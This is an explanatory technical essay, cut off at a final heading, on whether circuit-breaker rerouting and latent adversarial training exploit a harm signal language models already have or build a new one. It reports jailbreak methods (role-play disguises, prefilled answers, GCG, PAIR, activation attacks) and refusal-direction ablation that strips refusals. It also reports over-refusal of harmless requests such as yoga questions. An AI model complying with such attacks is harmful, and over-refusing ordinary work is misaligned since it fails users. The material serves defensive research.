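# Does safety training on a model's internal representations reveal that it already knew requests were harmful, or build new harm detectors?

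## How a language model represents a request, and what safety training can change

Large language models are programs that continue text, and the companies that release them usually train them to decline harmful requests. Most of this safety training uses only text, pairing harmful requests with refusals so that the model becomes more likely to refuse. Internals-based safety training acts on activations, the numbers a model computes between reading a request and writing an answer. The main methods are representation rerouting (also called circuit breakers), which pushes activations on harmful text away from their original values, and latent adversarial training, which trains the model to behave safely even when its activations are perturbed to make it misbehave. Both make models resist attacks that were not included in the training. Some people infer that the models already recognised harm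 and that training only connected this recognition to behaviour. The rival explanation is that training created the recognition.

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, a small open chat model, on harmful requests placed inside hand-written disguises, such as a role-play about a character without rules. The model complied with 77.4% of them. They then applied representation rerouting for 150 steps of 16 examples each, which took 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Afterwards the model complied with 6.8%, although the training had not targeted those disguises. Did the model already recognise the harm before this training and answer anyway, or did the training give it a way of recognising harm that it had lacked?

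The Mistral numbers are slightly harder to interpret than they look, because the same model also complied with 57.8% of harmful requests that had no disguise. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the other model in the study, complied with only 12.4% of plain harmful requests, but with 84.9% when the attacker wrote the first words of its answer ("Sure, here's…"). After rerouting, that second figure was 3.3%. Whether Llama's refusals of plain requests show that it "knew" all along depends on what happens inside the model and on what counts as knowing.

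### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B the list has 4,096 entries. It then passes through a stack of 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Both parts add their output to the list and leave the rest of it standing. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step for token $i$ at layer $l$ as

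$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}).$$

After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

The list $x_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of token $i$ at layer $l$. The running sum that carries it from layer to layer is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, but which layers read from and write to. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it, so if layer 12 writes something that tracks harm, layer 30 can read it. Layer 30 may not do so, however, and much of the disagreement about internals-based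 training concerns this difference between a signal being available and being used.

A request also has many activations, one for each token at each layer. In a model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers each, a 20-token request produces 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers, and each token of the answer adds 32 more activations. Anyone who claims that the model "registered the harm" therefore has to specify at which tokens and layers.

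### Directions

There is no particular reason to expect any one of the 4,096 entries to measure harm. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, together with the matrices that read from and write to it, without changing the model's behaviour, so the individual entries have no special status. Researchers instead look for a direction, a line through the space of activations along which some property varies. Many researchers think models store concepts this way, and a good deal of evidence supports this hypothesis, but it is not proven.

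The usual recipe for finding a direction is the difference of means. Collect harmful prompts and harmless prompts, record the activation of each at a fixed layer and token position, average each group, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{t \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x(t).$$

Dividing $r$ by its length gives $\hat{r}$, an arrow of length one. Suppose activations had two entries instead of 4,096, and four prompts gave these values:

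| Prompt | Activation | Position along $\hat{r}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 6) | 7.2 |
| Harmful B | (6, 4) | 6.8 |
| Harmless C | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Harmless D | (3, 0) | 1.8 |

The harmful mean is (5, 5) and the harmless mean is (2, 1), so their difference is $r$ = (3, 4). Its length is 5, which makes $\hat{r}$ = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt's position along this direction is the dot product of its activation with $\hat{r}$. For A, that is 4 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.2. Either entry alone would also separate the two harmful prompts from the two harmless ones, but by a smaller margin. The closest harmful and harmless prompts are 1 apart on the first entry, 2 apart on the second, and 4.6 apart along $\hat{r}$.

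The subtraction captures whatever distinguishes the two groups, and the researcher chooses what to call it. If every harmful prompt concerned weapons and every harmless one concerned cooking, $r$ would mostly encode topic. Arditi and colleagues call their vector the refusal direction, though they computed it from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, not from refusals themselves. A chat model is also about to refuse the harmful prompts, so the vector mixes harmfulness with refusal.

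Token position helps separate a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in taking a harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the formatting tokens between the instruction and the reply. The two directions diverge in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *HARC* also averages activations over the first 32 tokens of the answer, and finds that a harm signal can appear there even when the activations on the prompt looked harmless. In the Mistral case, "the first time" therefore covers both reading the request and writing the answer, and the model may have registered harm during only one of them.

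### Reading an activation and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations without changing the model. A linear probe computes a score $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ is the activation, and classifies the prompt as harmful if the score is above zero. In the example, $w$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $b$ = −4.5 would put the boundary halfway between the two groups. A new prompt at (7, 1) scores 5.0 − 4.5 = 0.5, just above zero, so the probe classifies it as harmful. In practice, researchers usually fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled prompts.

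A powerful classifier could learn to identify harmful prompts by combining raw information in the activations, so its success would reveal little about the model. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, use linear probes for this reason, but note that their simplicity reduces the risk without removing it. A probe can also detect the wrong property. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained harm probes on prompt pairs that share alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". On a separate test set, those probes still flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous.

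Even a perfect probe has a further limit. Probing is correlational, as the glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses: it can establish that information is present in the activations, and it cannot establish that the model does anything with it. For that, researchers change the activation and watch the output. They mostly use two operations:

$$\text{addition: } x' = x + r, \qquad \text{ablation: } x' = x - (x \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}.$$

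Adding $r$ = (3, 4) to harmless prompt D moves it from (3, 0) to (6, 4), the same point as harmful prompt B. Ablation removes a prompt's position along the direction and leaves everything else unchanged. The prompt at (7, 1) has position 5, so ablation subtracts 5 × (0.6, 0.8) and leaves (4, −3), whose position along $\hat{r}$ is zero.

Arditi and colleagues tested both removing and adding the refusal direction in 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. Ablating the direction at every layer and token cut Llama-3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%. Adding it at a single layer made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. These results are much stronger evidence than a probe can give, because later layers evidently respond to the direction.

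A change in behaviour after ablation may partly reflect damage to the model's activations. In the worked example, the harmless prompts sit near 2 along $\hat{r}$, but ablation puts every prompt at 0, where no ordinary prompt lies. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises this problem for real models, noting that ablation does not guarantee a meaningful activation and that in one model it led to nonsense output. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that refusal depends on a single direction. It treats addition and ablation as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, which is a weaker claim than that the direction causally mediates it.

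### What training changes

The model computes its activations anew for each text. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the attention and MLP parts that stay the same from one text to the next.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. It teaches the model to predict the next token and produces a base model, which is not trained to answer questions and may well continue one with another question. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and good replies, and refusal training adds harmful requests that the model should decline. Developers often mix the two, and the result is called an instruct model, or chat model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by counting replies that open with a phrase such as "I can't". The base version of Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful prompts and the instruct version refused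 98%. The 21% figure conflicts with Arditi and colleagues' unqualified statement that base models do not refuse harmful requests.

Internals-based training usually comes after all this, and often it does not edit the existing weights directly. Zou and colleagues used low-rank adapters, or LoRA, a method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Where the model multiplies an input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_0$, LoRA freezes $W_0$ and adds a second path:

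$$h = W_0 x + BAx.$$

Training changes only the thin matrices $A$ and $B$. If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, meaning that $A$ has 16 rows and $B$ has 16 columns, the adapter holds about 131,000, under 1% as many. $B$ starts at zero, so at the first step the model behaves exactly as before. Subtracting $BA$ after training restores the original model, which makes it easy to run the same prompt through the model before and after training.

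Zou and colleagues froze the model's original weights and put adapters into every linear layer from layer 0 to layer 20. Each adapter changes the residual stream, so the frozen matrices above it receive different inputs and produce different outputs. Keeping the original weights frozen therefore doesn't settle whether the adapters route an old harm signal to a new place or help to compute a new one.

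### Two meanings of "before"

The claim that a model recognised harm "before training" can refer to the base model, before any safety training, or to the model just before the internals-based step. The latter is usually an instruct model that already refuses many requests, as were both models that Zou and colleagues started from. A harm signal in Mistral-7B-Instruct could therefore come from pretraining or from the later refusal training.

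Arditi and colleagues took refusal directions from four chat models and found that activations in the corresponding base models lined up with them well on harmful prompts and poorly on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They conclude that the representation already exists in the base model and that safety training repurposes it. Similarly, Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to the instruct versions. The probes separated safe from unsafe prompts about as well as before, although instruction tuning had rotated the direction between the two groups by 17 to 34 degrees.

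Du and colleagues tested transfer from base to instruct instead, and got a different result. They computed a refusal direction in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and used it to intervene on the instruct version. The instruct model still refused 95% of harmful prompts after they ablated this direction, compared with 1% after they ablated its own. Adding the base direction to harmless prompts produced refusals 8% of the time, compared with 100% for the instruct model's own direction. By contrast, a direction separating true from false statements transferred almost intact. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, likewise report that post-training moves the refusal direction away from the base model's, and that different training objectives move it to different places.

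These results are compatible. The first pair seems to show that a difference between harmful and harmless prompts can be read from a base model, though the prompt sets of Arditi and colleagues differ in wording and topic as well as in harm. Du and colleagues tested whether the base model's direction controls refusal in the finished model, and found that it mostly does not. However, adding the same direction to a version of Llama that had received only supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) did cause refusals on 85% of harmless prompts. Something related to harm appears to come from pretraining, while much of its link to refusal comes from post-training. In the Mistral case, then, finding a harm signal just before the 20 minutes of rerouting would show that rerouting had an existing signal to act on, but not whether pretraining or refusal training had produced it.

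## How representation rerouting and latent adversarial training work

The 20-minute rerouting run on Mistral used two datasets and two copies of the model. Zou and colleagues built the first dataset, the circuit breaker set, by having a language model without safety restrictions write short harmful requests in many categories, along with answers that complied. They removed examples worded too similarly to those in HarmBench, the benchmark of harmful requests and attacks that they used for testing. The second dataset, the retain set, contains text on which the model's behavior should stay the same. It combines ordinary conversations from the UltraChat dataset with XSTest, a dataset for catching exaggerated refusals. XSTest includes hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that share the words or topics of harmful ones.

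One copy of the model stays frozen, and the other has the low-rank adapters in layers 0 to 20. Both copies process the same text, and the training compares their activations at layers 10 and 20. Neither copy generates text during training, because the answers are already in the data.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed different training data because it usually refuses harmful requests, so a harmful request followed by a harmful answer may not produce the activations that occur in a successful attack. Zou and colleagues therefore added examples that kept the harmful answer but removed the request. This cut Llama's attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that obtain harmful output, from 5.8% to 2.5% on average over six attacks. They also added refusals to Llama's retain set. Without those refusals, the ASR was only 0.6%, but the model lost some general ability.

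They made neither change for Mistral, explaining that Mistral-7B is not trained with refusal mechanisms, but their results table lists it as refusal-trained. If Mistral had little or no refusal training, any harm signal it had before rerouting must have come mostly from pretraining or ordinary instruction tuning.

Llama's training data probably teach it more about harmful answers than about harmful requests. A refusal example in the retain set normally begins with a harmful request, and training tries to keep the model's activations on that request unchanged. If a similar request remains in the circuit breaker set, training also pushes its activations away from their original values, because Zou and colleagues apply the rerouting loss to both user and assistant text. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations on a request cannot depend on the answer that follows,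 and training can satisfy both goals only on the answer.

### The rerouting loss

Write $h$ for an activation in the frozen copy and $h'$ for the activation of the same token, at the same layer, in the adapted copy. The subscript $s$ marks text from the circuit breaker set and $r$ marks text from the retain set. The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_s, h'_s)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h_r - h'_r \rVert_2, \qquad \mathcal{L} = c_s\mathcal{L}_s + c_r\mathcal{L}_r.$$

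The cosine is the dot product of the two activations divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so pushing the activations beyond a right angle does not reduce the loss further. The retain term is the Euclidean distance between the two activations.

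The weights of the two terms change during the run. At step $t$ of $T$,

$$c_s = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right), \qquad c_r = \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}.$$

Zou and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 5 for Mistral and 10 for Llama, with $T$ = 150. At first, almost all the weight is on the harmful text, and by the last step both terms have weight $\alpha/2$.

Here is the calculation halfway through the Llama run, with activations of two entries:

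| Text | Frozen copy | Adapted copy | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | cosine = 24/25 = 0.96 |
| Ordinary | (2, 1) | (2.3, 1.4) | distance = 0.5 |

At step 75 the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, so the loss is 7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 8.45. If training moves the harmful activation to (4, −3), the cosine drops to zero and only the 1.25 from the ordinary text remains. Moving it to (40, −30) or (−3, −4) would give the same loss. The harmful term penalizes only similarity to the original activation, so it doesn't determine where the activation moves.

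The best destination for harmful activations seems to depend on the model. Zou and colleagues also tried moving them towards random vectors. On Llama, this gave an average attack success rate of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral, it gave 6.1%, compared with 7.0%, though the model lost some capability. Zou and colleagues mention the refusal direction as another possible destination but did not try it.

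Rerouting also doesn't train the model to produce any particular text in response to harmful prompts. Under attack, the rerouted model often starts a harmful answer and then lapses into meaningless text. If rerouting does connect a harm signal the model already had to its behaviour, the result is often incoherent text rather than a refusal.

### What rerouting achieved

The headline results date from 2024:

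| | Mistral before | Mistral after | Llama-3 before | Llama-3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ASR | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Open LLM (six tests of knowledge and reasoning) | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |
| Refusals of harmless real requests | 2.0% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 6.2% |

The average covers plain requests and nine kinds of attack. For comparison, Zou and colleagues tested R2D2, a version of Mistral adversarially trained against GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to add to the request. R2D2 resisted GCG slightly better than the rerouted model did. The attack succeeded 7.8% of the time against R2D2 and 11.2% against the rerouted model. But when the attacker wrote the opening of the answer, R2D2 complied 46.9% of the time and the rerouted model 4.9%. R2D2 also scored only 6.0 on MT-Bench.

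Rerouting did worse in later tests. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, attacked the rerouted Llama with optimised vectors in place of words, trying six settings for each request and keeping the most harmful result. Zou and colleagues had reported an ASR of 9.6% for their own version of this attack. Simko and colleagues found 29% with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader, and 90% with HarmBench's classifier. They think the classifier often judges an answer by its opening words, even if the rest is nonsense. That would make it poorly suited to evaluating rerouted models, which tend to produce such answers.

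Other researchers have had to retrain rerouting for newer models. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used 500 training steps because 150 did not seem to be enough for Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. Chua and colleagues tested rerouting as a baseline against four attacks, and it cut the average attack success rate from 43.0% to 12.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 63.2% to 50.9% on Qwen-2.5-7B. Qwen may have had a weaker harm signal for rerouting to use, but the result could equally reflect unsuitable settings.

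### Latent adversarial training

Ordinary adversarial training searches for inputs that make a model fail and then trains the model to behave well on them. Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes the search inside the model. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide the model at one layer. The lower part $f$ turns the input $x_i$ into activations, and the upper part $g$ turns those into an output. The training objective is

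$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\lVert \delta_i \rVert \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y_i$ is the desired output and $\delta_i$ is a perturbation, a list of numbers added to the activations.

Each round has two stages. In the inner stage, the weights stay fixed while an optimiser adjusts $\delta_i$ step by step to make the desired output less likely. Whenever $\delta_i$ grows longer than the bound $\epsilon$, the procedure shrinks it back, because an unbounded perturbation could overwhelm everything the model had computed about the input. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range found in the current batch, to keep the search out of regions irrelevant to real inputs. In the outer stage, the perturbation stays fixed while training adjusts the weights to make the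 desired output likely again.

They reasoned that the space of possible inputs is too large to search, and that a failure that is hard to trigger with an input may be easier to trigger by changing the model's activations. They were not trying to defend against someone who can edit activations. The clearest gains from latent adversarial training over ordinary adversarial training were in image classification. In some of their language-model experiments, both methods made the model more susceptible to a hidden trigger they had planted earlier.

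The search in this version is untargeted, since it pushes the model away from a good answer without specifying a bad one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made it targeted. Each of their training examples has a harmful prompt $x$, a refusal $y$ and a harmful answer $\tilde{y}$. One language model wrote the prompts, a second wrote the harmful answers and a third wrote the refusals. The inner stage lowers

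$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(\tilde{y} \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(y \mid x, \delta)\big),$$

which makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. The outer stage lowers the same expression with the two answers exchanged:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{defence}} = -\log P(y \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - P(\tilde{y} \mid x, \delta)\big).$$

A further term preserves ordinary behaviour. For Llama-3, it penalises changes in the model's predictions on UltraChat conversations, and the procedure does not perturb the activations on those conversations.

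Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four layers (8, 16, 24 and 30) at once, with a separate bound for each. They perturb only the prompt's tokens because the two stages use different answers. A harm signal that arises while the model processes the answer is therefore not perturbed directly, although the answer's activations still depend on the perturbed prompt.

### What latent adversarial training achieved

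The fairest baseline is refusal training on the same kind of data without perturbations. In these experiments the baseline also used both halves of the defence loss, so it trained the model away from harmful answers as well as towards refusals. The ASRs for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

| | Plain request | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.6% | 8.9% | 48.8% | 15.1% | 19.7% | 16.5% |
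| Refusal training | 0.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 3.3% |
| With embedding and latent perturbations | 0.0% | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewording the request. Prefilling supplies the start of the answer. AutoPrompt, like GCG, searches for a string of tokens, and the many-shot attack combines GCG with a long series of examples in the prompt. The average attack success rate over the six columns is 19.6% for the original model, 6.0% after refusal training and 1.8% with the perturbations. The perturbed training took nine times as much computation, and the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 61.3% instead of 63.9%.

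It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from LAT. The model in the last row was also adversarially trained on its token embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer. Sheshadri and colleagues give no Llama-3 result for embedding perturbations alone, but they do give one for Llama-2-7B-chat. There, refusal training with embedding perturbations cut the ASR of PAIR from 17.7% to 3.0% and of GCG from 16.8% to 1.9%, so embedding perturbations might account for much of the Llama-3 gain too. A separate comparison supports the use of targets, since untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT on most attacks but much worse on prefilling and GCG.

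We can't use these figures to rank LAT against rerouting, because the same unmodified model scored differently in the two sets of tests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 84.9% of prefilled requests in Zou and colleagues' tests and 48.8% in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests. Part of the gap comes from the grader, since the 48.8% rises to 72.9% with HarmBench's classifier.

Later versions mostly change how the perturbation is made. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2024), known as ReFAT, trains the model to refuse while ablating a direction much like Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction. This ablation replaces the search for a perturbation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) presents a method that takes less compute than adversarially training all the weights.

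Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, object that a single perturbation per step provokes only one style of harmful answer. Their method finds a set of perturbations at an early layer that cause large changes at a deeper one, each different from the others. They also reran targeted LAT on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that it raised refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts close in meaning to harmful ones, from 10.0% to 38.4%. Their own method raised refusals to 19.5%.

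The OR-Bench result looks quite different from that of Sheshadri and colleagues, whose Llama-3 model complied with 99.8% of benign requests. Those requests resembled harmful ones in style, whereas OR-Bench prompts are close to harmful requests in meaning. A model that refuses so many OR-Bench prompts may be responding partly to their topic.

### What each loss demands

To satisfy the rerouting loss, low-rank adapters must change the model's representations very little on retain text and a great deal on circuit breaker text, so they have to depend on something that differs between the two. The loss does not specify any particular direction or concept. Harmfulness would work, and so might a mixture of topic, tone and the step-by-step format of instructions, as long as that mixture separates XSTest's alarming but harmless prompts from the circuit breaker text.

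People decide what counts as harmful when they choose the training data. In rerouting, a text counts as harmful because someone put it in the circuit breaker set. Zou and colleagues also used the circuit breaker and retain sets as labelled data to train a harm probe. In targeted LAT, people label a prompt as harmful by pairing it with a refusal as the right answer, and they pair ordinary conversations with helpful answers.

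Both methods would work similarly with other labels. Zou and colleagues suggest rerouting for copyrighted or private text, and Sheshadri and colleagues used LAT to help Llama-2 forget Harry Potter. Successful forgetting would be little evidence that Llama-2 already regarded Harry Potter as off limits. The model had presumably learned to recognise the subject, and the researchers decided how it should respond. With harmful requests, it is less clear how much of the recognition the model already had and how much it learned from the labels.

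Simko and colleagues point out that the rerouting loss compares the model's activations on each text only with the frozen copy's activations on the same text, and never compares harmful text with ordinary text. Any separation between the two kinds arises because one set of adapters has to satisfy both terms of the loss. Their own method separates them explicitly, by pulling harmful activations towards a common average and pushing ordinary ones away from it. One version also borrows from LAT, using a small attack network inside the model to produce harmful activations that resemble ordinary ones.

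HARC, the method of Chua and colleagues, does specify the signal. On a harmful prompt, it adds a loss that refers to the model's harmfulness and refusal directions:

$$\max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where each $p$ is the cosine between an activation and the corresponding direction, and $m$ is the smallest value that incurs no penalty. It applies a similar loss to the answer. Chua and colleagues say openly that HARC amplifies an existing harm signal and does not construct one. This is coupling by design, whereas for rerouting and LAT coupling is only one of the possible outcomes.

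On Qwen, HARC reduced the average attack success rate to 13.3%, compared with 50.9% for rerouting. The named directions may not explain the whole difference, because HARC also trains the model to produce refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without the directions, reached 25.7%, although it made the model refuse many more harmless prompts.

### Whether training hides the existing signal

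Rerouting leaves the model's original signals available, so adapters below layer 10 can use whatever the frozen weights compute there, including any harm signal. If one signal already separates the two sets well, using it is probably the easiest way to lower the loss in 150 steps. Deleting the requests from some of Llama's examples removes the evidence in that text but leaves the activations on the remaining text intact.

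LAT can hide a signal that the model already has. In the earlier two-entry example, harmful prompt B was at 6.8 along $\hat{r}$, and the boundary between harmful and harmless was at 4.5. A perturbation of length 3 against $\hat{r}$ moves B to 3.8, on the harmless side. If the model's refusal depended only on this position, the model would now comply, and the outer stage would have to change the weights until the model refused again.

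It could do so by strengthening the old signal or by using more evidence. If training moves B out to position 9, the same perturbation leaves it at 6, still on the harmful side. Alternatively, suppose a second signal, at right angles to $\hat{r}$, also distinguished harmful prompts. Lowering both signals by 3 would take a perturbation of length about 4.2, which exceeds the bound of 3. Strengthening the old signal would fit the coupling account, while combining it with others would be closer to assembly. The LAT loss rewards both, so it encourages the use of other evidence but doesn't require it.

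The search might also leave the harm signal unchanged, because it is optimized to make a harmful answer likely and may do this by strengthening whatever makes the model comply. ReFAT is more direct, because it always removes the average difference between the model's representations of harmful and harmless instructions. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* reports that this removal approximates the perturbation that most harms safety. ReFAT also recomputes the difference every four training steps, so if the model's harm signal shifts to a new direction, ReFAT removes that direction after the next update.

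Chen and colleagues tested whether perturbations affect what a model learns from the same refusal data. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training without perturbations lowered the training loss fastest and furthest, but produced the model that was easiest to attack. One targeted perturbation per step made the model harder to attack, and 64 dissimilar ones helped much more. Evidently the model could fit the refusal examples in a way that failed under attack, and the perturbations discouraged this. The experiment does not show whether the model strengthened an old signal or combined several.

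Sheshadri and colleagues' version perturbs only harmful prompts, so a model could also lower the training loss by learning to refuse when it detects the perturbation instead of the harm. That cannot explain all of the trained model's robustness, since text attacks contain no such perturbation. Chen and colleagues remove this cue by perturbing ordinary prompts as well and training the model to answer them as it did before.

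## What "already knew" and "new detector" can mean

Someone who says that Mistral "already knew" the disguised requests were harmful could mean any of five things about the model before rerouting:

| Name | Claim about the model before training |
|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can read harm from the activations. |
| Computed | Some part of the model works out harm as such, and not only the topic, the intent and whatever else harm depends on. |
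| Used | Later layers depend on that result. |
| Available | The result can lead the model to refuse, or to call the request harmful when someone asks. |
| Learnable | The model would come to recognise harm after a little training. |

The four claims from decodable to available are in order of increasing strength, and none of the first three guarantees the next. Learnable is a prediction about what training would do, and it could be true of a model for which the other four are false.

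All five also depend on which requests are meant. Llama-3 refuses most plain harmful requests, so it already has some signal that correlates with harm in those requests. That signal may not appear when the same request is placed inside a role-play.

### Decodable but not computed

Suppose a model tracks two features of each request. Feature $c$ is 1 if the topic is dangerous and 0 otherwise, and feature $i$ is 1 if the person intends to hurt someone. A request counts as harmful when both are 1.

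| Request | $c$ | $i$ | Harmful? | $c + i - 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe | 0 | 0 | No | −1.5 |
| How miners store explosives | 1 | 0 | No | −0.5 |
| A poem to make a rival cry | 0 | 1 | No | −0.5 |
| A bomb to use on a rival | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.5 |

The score in the last column is positive only for the harmful request, so a linear probe classifies all four correctly. But the model only holds $c$ and $i$ in two separate entries of its activation, and only the probe combines them. The difference of means would mislead in the same way. The harmful mean is (1, 1) and the harmless mean is (1/3, 1/3), so a researcher would find a clear "harm direction" in a model that never computes harm.

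Computing harm would take very little more. One extra unit is enough:

$$h = \max(0,\; c + i - 1).$$

It equals 1 for the bomb request and 0 for the other three. A simple sum distinguishes $h$ from the ingredients. For any quantity $f$ in the model, take

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0).$$

This is 1 for $h$, but 0 for $c$, $i$ and every weighted sum of $c$ and $i$, including the probe's score (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0). In a real network, the result may not be in a single unit. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) observes that, in a network that has to judge whether two things are the same, the states carrying such a relation are generally not individual neurons or even sets of neurons.

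As the survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out, a probe's score depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model. If the dataset contained only bread recipes and bomb requests, a probe could score 100% on a model that had no information about intent. Hard negatives, such as the miners' question, add the missing cases of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

Now suppose that harm meant exactly one of the two features, which logicians call exclusive-or. A linear probe with score $w_c c + w_i i + b$ would need

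$$w_c + b > 0, \quad w_i + b > 0, \quad b < 0, \quad w_c + w_i + b < 0.$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $w_c + w_i + 2b > 0$, and adding the last two gives $w_c + w_i + 2b < 0$. These contradict each other, so no linear probe on $c$ and $i$ gets all four cases right. If a linear probe on a real model's activations succeeds at an exclusive-or, the model must have combined the features before that point.

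Some hazards do depend on a combination of features in this way. Switching off a smoke alarm is dangerous, and so is switching on an unlit gas burner, while switching the alarm on or the burner off is safe. Neither the device nor the direction of the switch indicates danger by itself. A harm probe that works on prompts like these is therefore better evidence that the model computes harmfulness than one that works where alarming features add up.

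### Computed but not used, used but not available

We can add the unit $h$ to the toy model but have it write only to an entry of the residual stream that no later layer reads. The model then computes whether a request is harmful, but deleting $h$ would not change its output.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a trained network in which readable information and used information came apart. They trained small transformers on an arithmetic task. Given a number $N$, a base $B$ and a digit position $D$, the model had to report that digit of $N$ in base $B$:

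$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

For 255 in base 16, the digit at position 0 is 15. The models got 99.83% of new combinations right. Linear probes at the token for $D$ explained 96% of the variation in the quotient $N/B^D$. This suggests that the models divide first and then work out the digit, as in the formula.

To check, they replaced what the output positions read from the $D$ token with what those positions would have read in a different problem. When the other problem differed only in $N$, or only in $B$, every answer stayed the same. When it differed only in $D$, 99.84% of answers switched to the other problem's answer. So this route carried the digit position, not the quotient. In a wider search, they found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ mostly travelled to the output separately and combined there.

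The result concerns one small arithmetic network, and the quotient might matter in some other way. Darade and Thorat also ran their probes on the networks before any training, when the weights were random, and could already decode much of the quotient. A random network mixes its inputs in many ways, and some of the mixtures happen to be useful to a probe. Successful decoding, even of something fairly complicated, may therefore show little about what a model has learned to do, which is a second reason for caution about harm probes.

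Use doesn't guarantee availability either. Suppose $h$ feeds the part of the toy model that sets the tone of an answer, so that bomb instructions come out grim, while refusal depends only on whether the request contains the word "illegal". Later computation uses $h$, but $h$ can't make the model refuse. Pretraining could produce something similar. Recognizing that a character has made a threat helps a model predict the next line of a crime novel, but predicting novels doesn't train it to connect that recognition to refusing a user.

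A model might also correctly label a request as harmful when asked to classify it, but comply when someone actually makes the request. This case fits the description "it knew and answered anyway" better than the others do.

### When an activation counts as a representation

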